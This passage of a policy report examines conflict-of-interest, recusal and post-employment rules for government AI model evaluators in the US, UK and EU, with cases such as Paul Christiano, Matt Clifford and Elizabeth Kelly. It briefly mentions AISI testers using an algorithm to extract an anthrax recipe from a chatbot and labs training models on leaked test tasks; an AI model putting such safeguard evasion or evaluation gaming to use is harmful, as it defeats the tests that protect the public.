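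Valori's *Conflitto di interessi a Bruxelles* cites Corporate Europe Observatory's claim that Snabe still owns more than $4m of shares in C3.ai and Google Cloud. Google Cloud has no shares of its own, so this presumably means shares in Alphabet. If the figure is right, his holdings are hard to reconcile with the ban on keeping large interests in companies under the Commission's authority. The Commission could reply that writing a report on industrial AI gives him little power over the price of Alphabet's shares.

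The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 10 September because the Commission had not answered a letter from four campaign groups, according to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026). A second case, dating from November, concerns the appointment itself (European Ombudsman, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations*, 2026). Ombudsman Anjinho will examine whether the Commission properly identified, assessed and managed any conflict, according to UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates appointment of Siemens chair as AI envoy*. The case still appears to be open. Her answer could matter to evaluators because it may show how much an adviser with large shareholdings can keep under Article 11a.

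### Ruth at the AI Office

Suppose Ruth applies to the AI Office as a contract agent straight from Lab A. She has EU nationality, which contract agents normally need. On the recruitment form she reports her shares, her job at Lab A and her husband's ties to Lab B.

The Commission would almost certainly expect her to sell the Lab A shares. Until she did, she would have to stay out of tests of Lab A's models and probably those of its competitors, because Article 11a covers indirect interests. After the sale, the appointing authority would still have to decide whether her friendships and recent job there could impair her independence. The Staff Regulations set no fixed period for excluding her on these grounds, so the authority could let her test Lab A's models at once or keep her away from them for years.

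Her husband's job is a greater threat to her position. The Commission would keep her from working on Lab B's models, and it could move her to another post if it found his job incompatible with hers.

If she instead applies to the scientific panel and keeps her university job, she passes the employment part of the independence test as soon as she leaves Lab A. If she owns ordinary shares and has no continuing agreement with the lab, she may pass the rest too.

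| Ruth's situation | As a contract agent | As a panel member |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping $3m of Lab A shares | Almost certainly forbidden | Possible, with restrictions |
| Evaluating Lab A's model soon after selling | The appointing authority decides | The AI Office decides |
| Evaluating Lab B's model | No | Almost certainly not |
| Helping to write a general benchmark | Possibly, after selling | Possibly, depending on her restrictions |
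| What the public can see | Nothing | Her shares, her former job and her husband's relevant interests |

By the time she files the form, Ruth would have to give her husband the Commission's privacy notice and tell him that the Commission will publish his interests.

When Lab A offers her a job eighteen months later, she should report her interest in it, whichever role she holds. As a contract agent, she would have to stop testing Lab A's models while she considered the offer, and the Commission could restrict or forbid the move under Article 16. As a panel member, she would have to report the planned job promptly and leave the panel before starting it.

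## When is recusal enough?

Recusal is enough when the conflict concerns one company, somebody independent can take over the work, and a third party can check that the official stayed away. Government bodies that test AI often can't meet the second condition, because they have few specialists and only a handful of companies to test. In September 2026, Paul Christiano and Matt Clifford each tried to combine a public role with one at a lab. Christiano kept both by promising to stay out of all model evaluations, while Clifford gave up his public role within days.

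### What recusal has to achieve

An official with a conflict has to stay out of the decision. In a model test, that includes choosing the tasks, eliciting the model's capabilities and scoring the results. An evaluator who recused only from signing off on the results would still have most of the opportunities to bias them.

Informal influence is harder to stop. Suppose Ruth stays out of tests of Lab A's model but sits next to the person running them. Without meaning to protect anyone, she might remark that a certain attack never works on Lab A's models, and the tester would have good reason to believe her and skip it. If she also manages the tester, the tester's next promotion depends on her even if she never mentions Lab A, so the tester should report to somebody else for that test.

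Recusal also has to stop confidential information from reaching the wrong people. An official who still has a role at a lab could pass on test results or details of a competitor's unreleased model. An ethical wall keeps someone away from the files, conversations and meetings about a piece of work, but it can't remove what they already know. An evaluator who wrote last year's test tasks still remembers them, and a lab that learned the tasks could train its next model to do well on them.

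Somebody has to keep a record of which work a recused official must avoid, who does it instead, and any exceptions. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the recusal was followed. Publishing all of it might expose private finances or confidential tests, but an ethics official or auditor outside the team could still check it.

### What is left in a market of five labs

Suppose a government tests models from five labs, A to E, and a full-time evaluator does 40 weeks of project work a year. She spends 25 weeks testing single models (five weeks per lab), ten ranking all five labs' models against each other, and five on general methods, such as better ways to score AI agents. These proportions are invented, but the pattern would be similar with others.

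Now suppose she owns shares in Lab A. Each row of the table adds a restriction to the ones above it.

| Work she must stay out of | Weeks of work left |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Tests of Lab A's models | 35 |
| Comparisons of all five labs' models | 25 |
| Tests of Lab A's two closest rivals | 15 |
| Tests of the other two labs | 5 |

She has to give up work on the comparisons almost at once, because each one includes Lab A's model. Testing only the other four models wouldn't help, since every point she took off a competitor's score would help Lab A in the ranking.

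Whether she must also avoid the rivals depends on where she works. At CAISI she would probably keep 25 weeks of work, because American rules rarely treat an effect through a competitor as a conflict. A manager at AISI could limit her to 15 weeks, and the AI Office could limit her to the five weeks of methods work until she sold her shares.

Ruth also has a husband who works at Lab B. At CAISI, while she owned her shares, she would miss ten weeks of tests and ten weeks of comparisons, half the year in total. After she had sold them and finished her first year, she would still miss 15 weeks a year because of her husband's equity.

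Colleagues can cover for a recused evaluator on some tests but not others. Suppose a team of ten has two recruits from each of five labs, and each recruit must avoid only their former employer. Eight people are free to test any single model, which should be plenty. But nobody is free to compare models from all five labs, because everyone used to work for one of them. Hiring evenly from the labs doesn't solve this problem, so the team also needs some people who have never worked at a lab.

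Specialists who recuse themselves are harder to replace. Suppose three people can test for biological risks, and each test needs two of them, one to run it and one to check it. If each must avoid two of the five labs, chosen at random, each has a 60% chance of being free for a given test. The chance that at least two are free is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%, so roughly a third of tests would be short of staff. That share would fall to about 10% if each specialist had to avoid only one lab, and rise to about 65% if each had to avoid three.

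A recusal that is easy to grant can still make the test worse, because it can leave the manager short of staff. The manager can then delay the test, drop the second check or let somebody with a conflict take part. Labs often want to release a model within weeks, so a delayed test may come too late to matter.

### Paul Christiano at OpenAI and CAISI

On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano, formerly CAISI's head of AI safety, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He also became a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group, which builds the models, and a member of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. That committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026).

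The OpenAI Foundation described Christiano as a current senior technical adviser at CAISI. It added in a note at the end of its announcement that he would recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters and from all model evaluations.

Press reports differ on Christiano's status. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* described his CAISI role in the past tense. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported that he had left CAISI but still advised a safety office in the Commerce Department. The Foundation's version is probably the most reliable, because the Foundation is a party to the arrangement and because Christiano would not have needed to recuse himself if he had left the government.

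Neither the Foundation nor Christiano appears to have explained publicly why the recusal is so wide. The most likely legal reason, though this is an inference, is that section 208, the criminal statute, treats an organisation's financial interests as its directors' own. The Foundation holds a large equity stake in OpenAI Group, so Christiano would have a conflict even if he were unpaid and owned no shares himself.

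The usual ways around section 208 would not help Christiano much. OpenAI is private, so the exemptions for small shareholdings don't apply, and the Foundation's stake is probably too large for a waiver. At the $1.25tn valuation OpenAI has been seeking, each 1% of the company would be worth $12.5bn. An official could argue that the money belongs to a charity and not to him, but the waiver would be hard to defend in public.

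This explains why he must stay out of tests of OpenAI's models and of comparisons that include them. Given how American rules treat competitors, it probably doesn't explain why he must also stay out of tests of Anthropic's or Google's models, but there are good practical reasons for that. A director owes loyalty to the organisation he helps run, and CAISI's evaluators see unreleased models. Anthropic gives CAISI access voluntarily, and might reconsider if an OpenAI director could see the results.

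Barring Christiano from all evaluations is also easier to enforce. If he could work on some models, his colleagues would have to check each meeting, file and benchmark for a connection to OpenAI. Under the wider ban, anyone who saw him in an evaluation meeting would know he shouldn't be there.

Under these limits, he can do very little of CAISI's central work. In the invented year above, he would keep only the five weeks of work on general methods, and he would lose some of those if the methods were about to become a standard that OpenAI had to meet. That may be acceptable for an adviser, who can still comment on research or explain how alignment techniques work, but CAISI could hardly employ a full-time evaluator on those terms.

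The recusal also does not address what Christiano already knows. He worked on CAISI's evaluations, including tests of capabilities with national security implications, and now helps oversee safety at OpenAI, which CAISI tests. He can properly bring his general expertise to the company, but knowledge of unpublished test tasks would help it prepare for the next evaluation, and only his duty of confidentiality prevents him from sharing that knowledge. CAISI's testers also have to judge OpenAI's models knowing that one of their senior advisers sits on the committee that will receive any unfavorable results. CAISI does not appear to have published how it will enforce the recusal or who will check it.

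When Christiano joined the government in 2024, he left the trust that oversees Anthropic, according to Financial News. Leaving made sense because he was about to run the government's tests, and a recusal like the present one would have ruled out most of that job. Recusal became workable only once he was an adviser.

### Matt Clifford at ARIA and Anthropic

Since July 2022, Matt Clifford had chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research in fields from neurotechnology to climate science. He had also advised the prime minister on AI and helped set up the taskforce that became AISI. He was not an evaluator, and ARIA does not test frontier models for the government, but his case is relevant because officials examined a conflict involving a frontier lab, decided that recusal could manage it, and then had to defend that decision in public.

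In his letter of 18 September to the Commons science committee, McDonald said officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford intended to work for Anthropic. They assessed the conflict and agreed safeguards in August with the department's interim permanent secretary. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and information he obtained as chair would not be used to the company's advantage.

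Clifford's new job became public on 2 September. As managing director of international affairs, he was responsible for Anthropic's dealings with governments outside North America. Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns* described the post as full-time. Figueiredo (2026), in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*, reported that Anthropic defended the arrangement by pointing out that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decide on procurement and on spending within programmes.

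ARIA is also a customer of Anthropic and has a commercial licence with it, as it does with other AI providers, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Anthropic said that Clifford could not see the two organisations' commercial discussions, which ARIA's executives handled behind an ethical wall with help from outside lawyers. If so, ARIA had dealt with the most obvious conflict quite carefully. But an ethical wall around one contract doesn't remove the influence a chair usually has, to some degree, over an organisation's executives.

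Two days after the announcement, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, called the combination "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She also asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too significant for recusal to manage. On 6 September Clifford decided to resign, and he announced it the next day, saying he didn't want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out.

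The conflict itself seems not to have changed between August and 6 September. The department did not announce that the safeguards had failed, and Clifford's job at Anthropic had been public for only a few days. But people outside the department could now judge the arrangement. The department might have foreseen the objection if it had thoroughly imagined defending its decision in public, as the civil service guidance recommends.

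Clifford did not leave immediately. McDonald agreed that he would stay as chair until 6 November while the department began looking for a successor, under five conditions:

- Clifford had to stay out of discussions and decisions that might give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, including those that affected the wider AI sector.
- He could not use information from ARIA to help Anthropic, and had to keep sensitive government information confidential.
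- ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during the transition, and Clifford had to avoid all papers and discussions about possible ones.
- He could not use his position, or appear to use it, to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.
- He had to consider whether Anthropic's public positions conflicted with his duties as chair, and report any concerns early.

ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using these safeguards.

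These conditions address decisions, influence and information, and the fortnightly reports create a record, but several of the conditions still depend on Clifford's judgement. He would often be the first to notice that a decision might help Anthropic, and he would have to decide whether the benefit was disproportionate. That is hard to judge at an agency that funds AI research, because a grant for better AI hardware might help every lab and still help Anthropic most.

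The ban on partnerships removes the decision rather than the person. Nobody at ARIA could favour Anthropic in a partnership if ARIA agreed none. A funding agency can accept this for two months. A testing body would have to stop testing a lab's models for as long as it employed somebody with a conflict, which would benefit the lab.

The Next Web argued that the transition terms closely resembled the original ones and that only the end date was new. This may be a little unfair, since the fortnightly reports and the ban on partnerships might also have been new. McDonald only outlined the August safeguards, so outsiders can't compare the two sets properly. An end date is useful in any case, because it limits how much can go wrong.

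In the Business and Trade Committee's letter of 7 September, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Liam Byrne asked the business secretary what criteria officials had applied and how much weight they had given to appearances. He also asked the government to publish the assessment. In his letter to the other committee, McDonald gave the dates and the conditions but not the criteria, and he did not answer Onwurah's question about when recusal is not enough. He did ask officials to consider how the department could strengthen its handling of conflicts.

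Clifford's extension ran out on 6 November. By late November, the government appears not to have named a successor or published either the August assessment or the results of the department's review.

### The case for and against dual roles

The best argument for letting people hold both roles is that few people have the necessary expertise. If the government forces them to choose, many will choose the lab. An adviser who knows how a lab makes decisions may also give better advice than one who left the industry years ago.

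Some dual roles may also make the lab safer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that he was joining because OpenAI could do a lot to reduce it. He stressed that the estimates were personal, but if he is even roughly right, a demanding member of OpenAI's safety committee could do a great deal of good.

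That is a strong reason for him to join the board, though it would be just as strong if he had resigned from CAISI. The case for keeping both roles depends on what CAISI still gets from him. His greatest expertise is in evaluating frontier models, and he can't use it there, so the benefit may be fairly small. An adviser with a narrower recusal would be more useful to CAISI but would also have more opportunities to favour the lab.

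Supporters can also point out that both men's ties were public and that nobody has accused Clifford of doing anything improper. Disclosure does help, as MPs could object to Clifford's arrangement only because they knew about it. The lack of accusations is weaker evidence, since outsiders had only a few days to look at the original arrangement and a casual remark to a colleague would leave no trace.

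Critics of Clifford's move were concerned about more than individual decisions. Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, objected that British start-ups would have to compete with a very well-connected lobbyist who was supposed to champion them against American companies. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, argued that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can weaken the government's position when it wants to urge caution. Recusal from ARIA's decisions wouldn't have answered either objection, and resigning as chair didn't either, because Clifford kept his contacts and knowledge.

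Public trust matters more for a testing body than for a research funder. Christiano wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Government tests are one of the few ways to verify a lab's claims from outside, and they lose some of their value if the public suspects that a tester favors the lab. Even scrupulous recusal may not remove that suspicion, particularly when the test reports are secret.

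Clifford's agency had plenty of work unrelated to AI, so he could have stayed out of many decisions and still been a useful chair. An evaluator at CAISI or AISI does not have as much other work to do. Before agreeing to a dual role, a testing body could list the tasks the person would still be free to do and ask whether it would hire somebody for those tasks alone.

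## What may an evaluator do after leaving?

An evaluator can usually take a job at a frontier lab soon after leaving government, often the next day. American law doesn't forbid the job. British officials can delay it or attach conditions, and the European Commission can forbid it for up to two years. Most rules cover how evaluators behave while discussing the job, whom they contact afterwards and what they keep secret.

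### Negotiating with a lab while testing its models

Under American ethics regulations, putting off a lab's offer doesn't count as refusing it. So a CAISI evaluator who replies "ask me again when this test is finished" is seeking employment and must hand the test to someone else. An evaluator who sends a lab an unsolicited résumé can return to the work after two months if the lab hasn't replied. Once negotiations begin, section 208 also applies, and continuing the test could be a crime.

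Britain relies on the general duty to declare interests, so an AISI evaluator should tell their manager as soon as they become interested in a lab's offer. When a department approves a move, it normally tells the official to stay out of commercial discussions that could involve the new employer until they leave. That works for an official who buys software, but testing a model isn't a commercial discussion, so AISI would have to separately tell the evaluator to stay out of tests of the lab's models.

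The AI Office's staff must likewise report a job offer from a lab they supervise, and the appointing authority then decides what they may still work on.

None of the three systems deals well with an evaluator who plans to apply to a lab next year but has not yet contacted it. An American in that position can lawfully test the lab's models until they send a résumé. A British manager could treat the plan as a potential conflict, but only if the evaluator mentioned it.

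### Can the government forbid the job?

The main American law on former officials is section 207 of the criminal code. According to an older summary by the Office of Government Ethics, *18 U.S.C. § 207*, none of the law's restrictions bars anyone from accepting a job with any employer. They limit what a former official does for the new employer, and most apply only to dealings with the government. An evaluator could leave CAISI and start making a lab's next model harder to attack the next working day.

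Britain's Business Appointment Rules require many officials to seek approval before taking a new job. The process depends on the official's grade.

| Grade | How long the Rules apply | Who decides | Who publishes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent secretaries and directors general | Two years | The prime minister, on the Civil Service Commission's advice | The Civil Service Commission |
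| Directors and deputy directors | Two years | The department | The department |
| Everyone below deputy director | Normally one year | The department | Nobody |

Under the current *Business appointment rules for Crown servants*, officials in the top row must apply for every new job they want during the two years. Others need to apply only in certain circumstances, such as when they have had official dealings with the new employer or seen its competitors' confidential commercial information. An AISI tester who wants to join a lab would often meet both conditions. A department can also set a longer period, of up to two years, for particular junior posts, which would let the government treat AISI's testers more like senior officials.

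The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on jobs for former ministers and the most senior officials until the government closed it in October 2025. Its work was split between two bodies, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. The Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards (2026), Sir Laurie Magnus, took over former ministers' cases and had decided 61 by the end of March 2026. The Civil Service Commission took over those of senior officials. The closure changed very little for ordinary evaluators, because departments already handled their applications.

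The European Commission has the strongest power of the three. Under Article 16 of the Staff Regulations, former staff must notify it of any job they intend to take within two years of leaving, including unpaid work. If the job relates to their work in their last three years of service and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests, the Commission can forbid it or approve it with conditions. If the Commission doesn't reply within 30 working days, the job counts as approved.

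These duties also apply to the temporary and contract agents who do much of the AI Office's technical work. They don't apply to scientific panel members or consultancies' employees, who are not Commission staff, so the Commission can't use Article 16 to stop a panel member from joining a lab.

EU institutions have been reluctant to use their power to forbid a job. In 2020 the European Ombudsman found that the European Banking Authority, an EU agency under the same Staff Regulations, should have forbidden its executive director, Adam Farkas, to head a lobby group for large banks. The authority had approved the move with conditions. Alemanno (2026), in *The EU's Blind Spot on Staff Ethics*, counts this among several cases that exposed weaknesses in the system.

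### Section 207's limits on contacting the US government

Three limits in section 207 matter most to evaluators. The official text is in GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*.

| How long | Whom it covers | Which work | Whom they may not try to influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently | Anyone who worked on a matter personally and substantially | That matter | Any federal agency or court |
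| Two years | Anyone responsible for a matter during their last year | That matter | Any federal agency or court |
| One year | Senior staff | Anything on which they seek official action | Their former department or agency |

All three restrictions cover only communications and appearances made on behalf of someone else with the intent to influence the government, so a former evaluator can still help a lab behind the scenes. Suppose one of CAISI's testers finds that a lab's model can plan cyberattacks, then joins the lab, and the Commerce Department proposes export controls because of that test. The former tester can never argue the lab's case about that test to the department, but they can draft the argument for a colleague to present, as long as they don't intend officials to know it came from them.

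The permanent limit applies only to a particular matter that involved specific parties at the time. A test of one named model seems to qualify, as does a contract or access agreement with one lab. A general benchmark does not qualify because it names no company. Its designer could therefore move directly to a lab and ask CAISI to change the benchmark. Section 208, the conflict rule for current employees, is broader and can also cover a standard for a whole industry.

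A test of a lab's next model is probably a new matter, because the product, the results and perhaps the tasks are different, even though the company is the same. An ethics official could disagree if both tests took place under one access agreement, particularly if the former evaluator helped negotiate it. A former evaluator who tested a lab's earlier model would be wise to ask CAISI for advice before contacting it about later ones.

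The two-year limit mainly affects managers. If a team leader's staff tested five labs' models in the leader's last year, the leader may not represent anyone before the government on any of those tests for two years. The limit can apply even to a former employer's tests that the leader was recused from, because the leader was still responsible for the people who ran them.

The one-year limit depends mostly on pay. It covers anyone whose basic pay was at least 86.5% of level II of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top federal appointees. In 2025 that was about $195,000, not counting supplements for expensive areas. A CAISI director would probably meet the threshold, but most testers would not. Part-time advisers are exempt if they worked fewer than 60 days in their last year.

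Congress also lets agencies ask the Office of Government Ethics to exempt a position that this limit covers because of its pay. The agency must show that the limit would make qualified people unduly hard to find and that lifting it would create no potential for undue influence. CAISI could plausibly show that the people it needs are scarce, but it would find it much harder to show that a former senior tester couldn't use their influence at CAISI to help a lab.

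The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Such a move could widen the restrictions on staff after they leave government. Section 207 treats someone on loan from one agency to another as an employee of both. The Office of Government Ethics can treat some bureaus as separate agencies, so that a former senior official may still contact the rest of the department, but it can't do this for offices within the Executive Office of the President. A senior tester on loan there could have to avoid lobbying a large part of the White House, as well as their old agency, for a year after leaving.

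For a year, former senior staff also may not represent a foreign government before US officials or advise it on how to influence them. If a former CAISI director joined AISI, they would have to stay out of any British effort to persuade the White House to let British testers see American models. A former director who joined an American lab could lobby for the same thing, though not at their old department or agency.

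### The exception for technical information

Labs and government testers need to discuss technical details, and a lab may want a former government evaluator to explain them. Section 207 allows this in two ways. The agency can set procedures for former officials to provide scientific or technological information. The agency's head can instead certify in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, that the person has outstanding technical qualifications, that a particular matter requires those qualifications, and that the person's help would serve the national interest.

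Under the first route, a former evaluator may communicate only to provide information. They could explain how a lab's safeguards work, or why its model crashed when CAISI ran it. They could not add that CAISI should raise the model's score or recommend an earlier release.

A technical conversation can easily turn into advocacy. If an agent failed a task because the test gave it too little memory, telling CAISI about the memory setting provides information but also implies that the result was unfair. Putting the exchange in writing, or having someone else from the lab make any request for a new test, would help separate sharing information from advocacy.

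The exception covers all three limits in the table. A chart in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *18 U.S.C. § 207 Exceptions and Waivers* (2021) indicates that it doesn't cover the ban on helping foreign governments. Former officials may also testify under oath, although someone under the permanent limit generally can't be a lab's expert witness in the same matter without a court order. The one-year limit also allows unpaid statements based on a person's own special knowledge, but this would rarely help a lab's employee because the lab is paying them.

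### British and European limits on contact

When British departments approve a former official's new job, they usually impose a lobbying ban. It forbids the former official to communicate with the government to influence a decision or policy in the new employer's interests. The ban lasts two years at most but can cover any subject and the whole government, so it is much broader than the permanent American limit. A former AISI tester under a standard ban couldn't ask a minister to support a lab's view on AI regulation, even if they had never worked on the subject.

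Bans on contacting government after leaving often allow contact that is "aligned with government policy" or maintains everyday relationships. These exceptions are reasonable for someone who joins a university but riskier for an evaluator who joins a lab, because AISI depends on good relations with the labs and government policy is to cooperate with them. A department could avoid this problem by barring former testers from discussing their new employer's test results with AISI for a year.

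In the EU, former senior officials generally may not lobby staff of their old institution for 12 months after leaving on matters they were responsible for in their last three years. A tester at the AI Office is unlikely to be senior enough for this rule to apply. Other staff face a lobbying ban only if the Commission makes it a condition of approving their new job.

### What must stay secret

Former evaluators may know a lab's unreleased capabilities, its competitors' weaknesses and the tasks that the government will use in future tests. A ban on lobbying does not protect this information, because former evaluators can share it with new colleagues without contacting the government.

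American officials who handle classified information sign an agreement to protect it for life, and leaking it can be a crime. But much of CAISI's testing is unclassified. Section 1905 of the criminal code forbids federal employees from disclosing companies' trade secrets, but its wording refers to current employees, so it may not cover former ones. A lab could sue a former tester for stealing its trade secrets. CAISI might also have a confidentiality agreement with the tester, though it doesn't appear to have published one.

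Section 207 bars former officials from using confidential information behind the scenes only in trade and treaty negotiations. For a year after leaving government, a former negotiator may not use such information to advise anyone on those talks. Congress has not written an equivalent rule for people who tested a company's products.

The usual British condition is broader. It bars former officials from disclosing privileged information or using it to benefit themselves or their new employers. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Rishi Sunak's role at Anthropic defines privileged information as non-public official information that a person gained through their office. The condition has no end date and normally carries no criminal penalty, although former officials can break the Official Secrets Act by making damaging disclosures about subjects such as defence or intelligence.

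Article 17 of the Staff Regulations prohibits AI Office staff from disclosing information they received through their work, even after they leave, unless it is already public. The AI Act also requires everyone involved in applying it, including outside experts, to keep trade secrets confidential.

A ban on use is hard to follow because people can't easily separate what they know from what they can do. For example, AISI's testers used a custom algorithm to get an anthrax recipe out of a chatbot. A former tester shouldn't take the algorithm's code to a lab, or tell the lab which competitors' models failed the same test. They can surely suggest that the lab test its safeguards with automated prompts, a method that is common knowledge in the field. Telling the lab that one unusual type of prompt works especially well is somewhere in between.

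### The British record

DSIT's published decisions are the best evidence of how a government applies these rules to people who join a frontier lab. The decisions for January 2025 to March 2026 cover ten officials. DSIT approved all ten moves and imposed no waiting periods. Two officials went to Anthropic, and none went to OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

James Lowe, the head of AI engineering, left on 1 December 2025 and joined Anthropic's technical staff the next day. Daisy McGregor, the deputy director for international AI policy, joined Anthropic's external affairs team in March 2025, eighteen days after leaving. The table uses DSIT's decisions for 2025 to compare their conditions with those for four other people.

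| Person | New employer | Time since leaving office | Limits on lobbying and contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Lowe | Anthropic | One day | None |
| Daisy McGregor | Anthropic | 18 days | No contact with government for three months, and a partial lobbying ban for a year |
| Liam Wilkinson, head of AI incubation | Tony Blair Institute | 13 days | Lobbying ban for a year |
| Sarah Derwent, deputy director of strategic engagement | One Small Thing, a charity | Eight days | Lobbying ban for two years |
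| Michael Potter, government chief digital officer | UKAI, an AI trade body | About 15 months | No lobbying or starting contact until two years after leaving |
| Rishi Sunak, prime minister | Anthropic | About 14 months | No lobbying or starting contact until two years after leaving |

Lowe had to avoid commercial discussions involving Anthropic while he was still in government, protect privileged information and keep checking the Rules before accepting any other job. His conditions did not include a lobbying ban. His move to an engineering job doesn't by itself explain this, because Wilkinson also took an engineering job, at the Tony Blair Institute, and DSIT (2026) banned him from lobbying for one year. The department may have had a good reason for the difference, but it didn't publish one.

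McGregor had to leave all live policy discussions immediately. For one year, she could not lobby for policies that would benefit Anthropic in particular, or for funding or contracts that would give it an unfair advantage. She seems to have been free to lobby for policies that would help every lab.

The department also explicitly allowed her to work on all parts of Anthropic's February 2025 agreement with the government. ACOBA's letter about Sunak describes that agreement as including joint work with AISI on evaluating AI capabilities and security risks. So once the three months had passed, she could represent Anthropic in its dealings with the government's testers. The exception is understandable, because her new job presumably included maintaining relations with government, but it allows the contact that a cooling-off period exists to limit.

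Potter's case came before the Civil Service Commission because he was more senior. The commission's *Paid appointment with UKAI Trade Organisation Limited* (2026) also barred him from advising on government contracts and on any policy or operational matter he had materially shaped. Among the table's cases for officials, only this last condition limits the substance of the work. A similar condition might keep a former evaluator from preparing a lab's models for tests they had helped to design.

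Potter and Sunak had been out of office for more than a year, yet they faced stricter conditions than the two officials who went to Anthropic within weeks of leaving. Their greater seniority partly explains this, since a former prime minister can reach almost anyone in government. But a recent tester is likely to know more about current models than either of them. The British conditions seem to depend more on a person's influence than on how useful their technical knowledge would be.

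Neither Lowe nor McGregor appears to have been an evaluator. The published decisions don't place either of them at AISI, and their titles suggest engineering and policy work. This isn't conclusive, because an AI engineer might well help with tests, but the two moves don't prove that labs are hiring away the people who evaluate their models.

Such moves could easily happen without appearing in the data. According to DSIT, its figures cover only deputy directors, directors and special advisers of similar rank. The Civil Service Commission publishes the cases of directors general and permanent secretaries, but nobody publishes those of staff below deputy director, who probably include AISI's best-paid researchers. Now that AISI has left DSIT, its senior leavers should appear in the Cabinet Office's figures, which are limited to the same grades (Cabinet Office, 2026).

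### Moves from the testing bodies to the labs

The clearest documented move from a government evaluator to a lab is Elizabeth Kelly's. She left her post as the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, in February 2025, and then joined Anthropic to lead its work on beneficial deployments, meaning uses of AI in areas such as education and health. In August 2024, while she was director, the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their new models before release.

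An agreement with one company is a particular matter involving specific parties. If Kelly worked on Anthropic's agreement personally and substantially, as a director almost certainly would, she is permanently barred from representing the company before the federal government on that agreement. She was probably also paid enough to fall under the one-year limit on contacting her old agency. But neither limit barred her from taking the job, and a role in beneficial deployments needn't involve discussing model tests with the government.

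Her move is more relevant to evaluators than McGregor's, because she ran the body that was preparing to test Anthropic's models. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced her. The incoming administration was likely to replace her whatever she did, so she had a good reason to look for work outside government.

Paul Christiano has also gone from CAISI to a lab's governing bodies. If the OpenAI Foundation is right that he still advises CAISI, he hasn't left government, and his permanent limits under section 207 will begin only when he leaves. Until then, his recusal and the rules for serving officials apply.

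No official British record shows an AISI evaluator joining a frontier lab, but the records omit most evaluators, so this is weak evidence that none has joined one. Matt Clifford, who helped set up the taskforce that became AISI, went to Anthropic while he chaired ARIA. There also appears to be no public record of anyone moving from the AI Office to a frontier lab, but its evaluation team is young and the Commission doesn't routinely publish decisions about junior staff.

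Sunak announced the institute that tests AI models, though he never tested one himself. Just before it closed, ACOBA considered his paid, part-time role as a senior adviser to Anthropic. It found no suggestion that he had made decisions in office in expectation of the job. For two years after he left office, he could advise the company only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and only where this didn't conflict with his work as prime minister. Anthropic agreed not to involve him in lobbying, and he said he would give the pay to charity. The two-year period ended in July 2026, so the only condition still in force is the ban on using privileged information.

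### What happens to people who break the rules

Violating section 207 is a crime, with the same maximum penalties as violating section 208. A prosecutor has to prove that the former official knowingly contacted the government and intended to influence it. That could be difficult if the contact was a casual technical conversation.

The British rules have no comparable penalty. The Civil Service Commission checks compliance only for the most senior officials, and it usually responds to a breach with a public letter. *Compliance with the Business Appointment Rules* (Stuart, 2026), for example, is a June 2026 letter to Samantha Harrison, a former interim permanent secretary at 10 Downing Street, about a breach involving her consultancy. Departments are responsible for everyone below that level, and an AISI researcher who broke a condition might never attract public attention.

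In a July 2026 review, the Ethics and Integrity Commission recommended a central public register of people and companies in serious breach of the Business Appointment Rules (Byline Times, 2026). It also said the Cabinet Office should explore sanctions for breaches (Civil Service World, *Cabinet Office “should explore sanctions” for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*, 2026). The government set up the Commission in October 2025 to advise on standards in public life, but minister Nick Thomas-Symonds (2025) told MPs that it would not have the power to investigate cases or take complaints.

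Naming companies in a government register could have more effect on the labs than naming individuals. A former tester who already has a well-paid job may not mind a critical entry, but a lab that sells to the government and wants a say in regulation has more to lose. The register would work only if somebody noticed the breach, which is unlikely when the department never published the conditions.

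The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption argued that publicity alone probably wouldn't deter people and called for legally enforceable sanctions. In *The lobbying review* (2026), the group also rejected the commission's worry that tougher penalties could discourage talented recruits, saying the government arguably shouldn't hire people who object to fair and clear rules. That reply is more convincing for ministers than for AISI, whose recruits could earn far more at a lab without facing such rules. The government appears not to have adopted the proposals yet. In its *Annual Letter to the Prime Minister on the health of ethical standards* of 13 October, the Ethics and Integrity Commission was still urging the government to speed up.

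EU institutions can discipline former staff, and can withhold part of the pension of those who already draw one. This is a real threat to a retired director but means very little to a 32-year-old contract agent who has joined a lab and won't draw a pension for decades.

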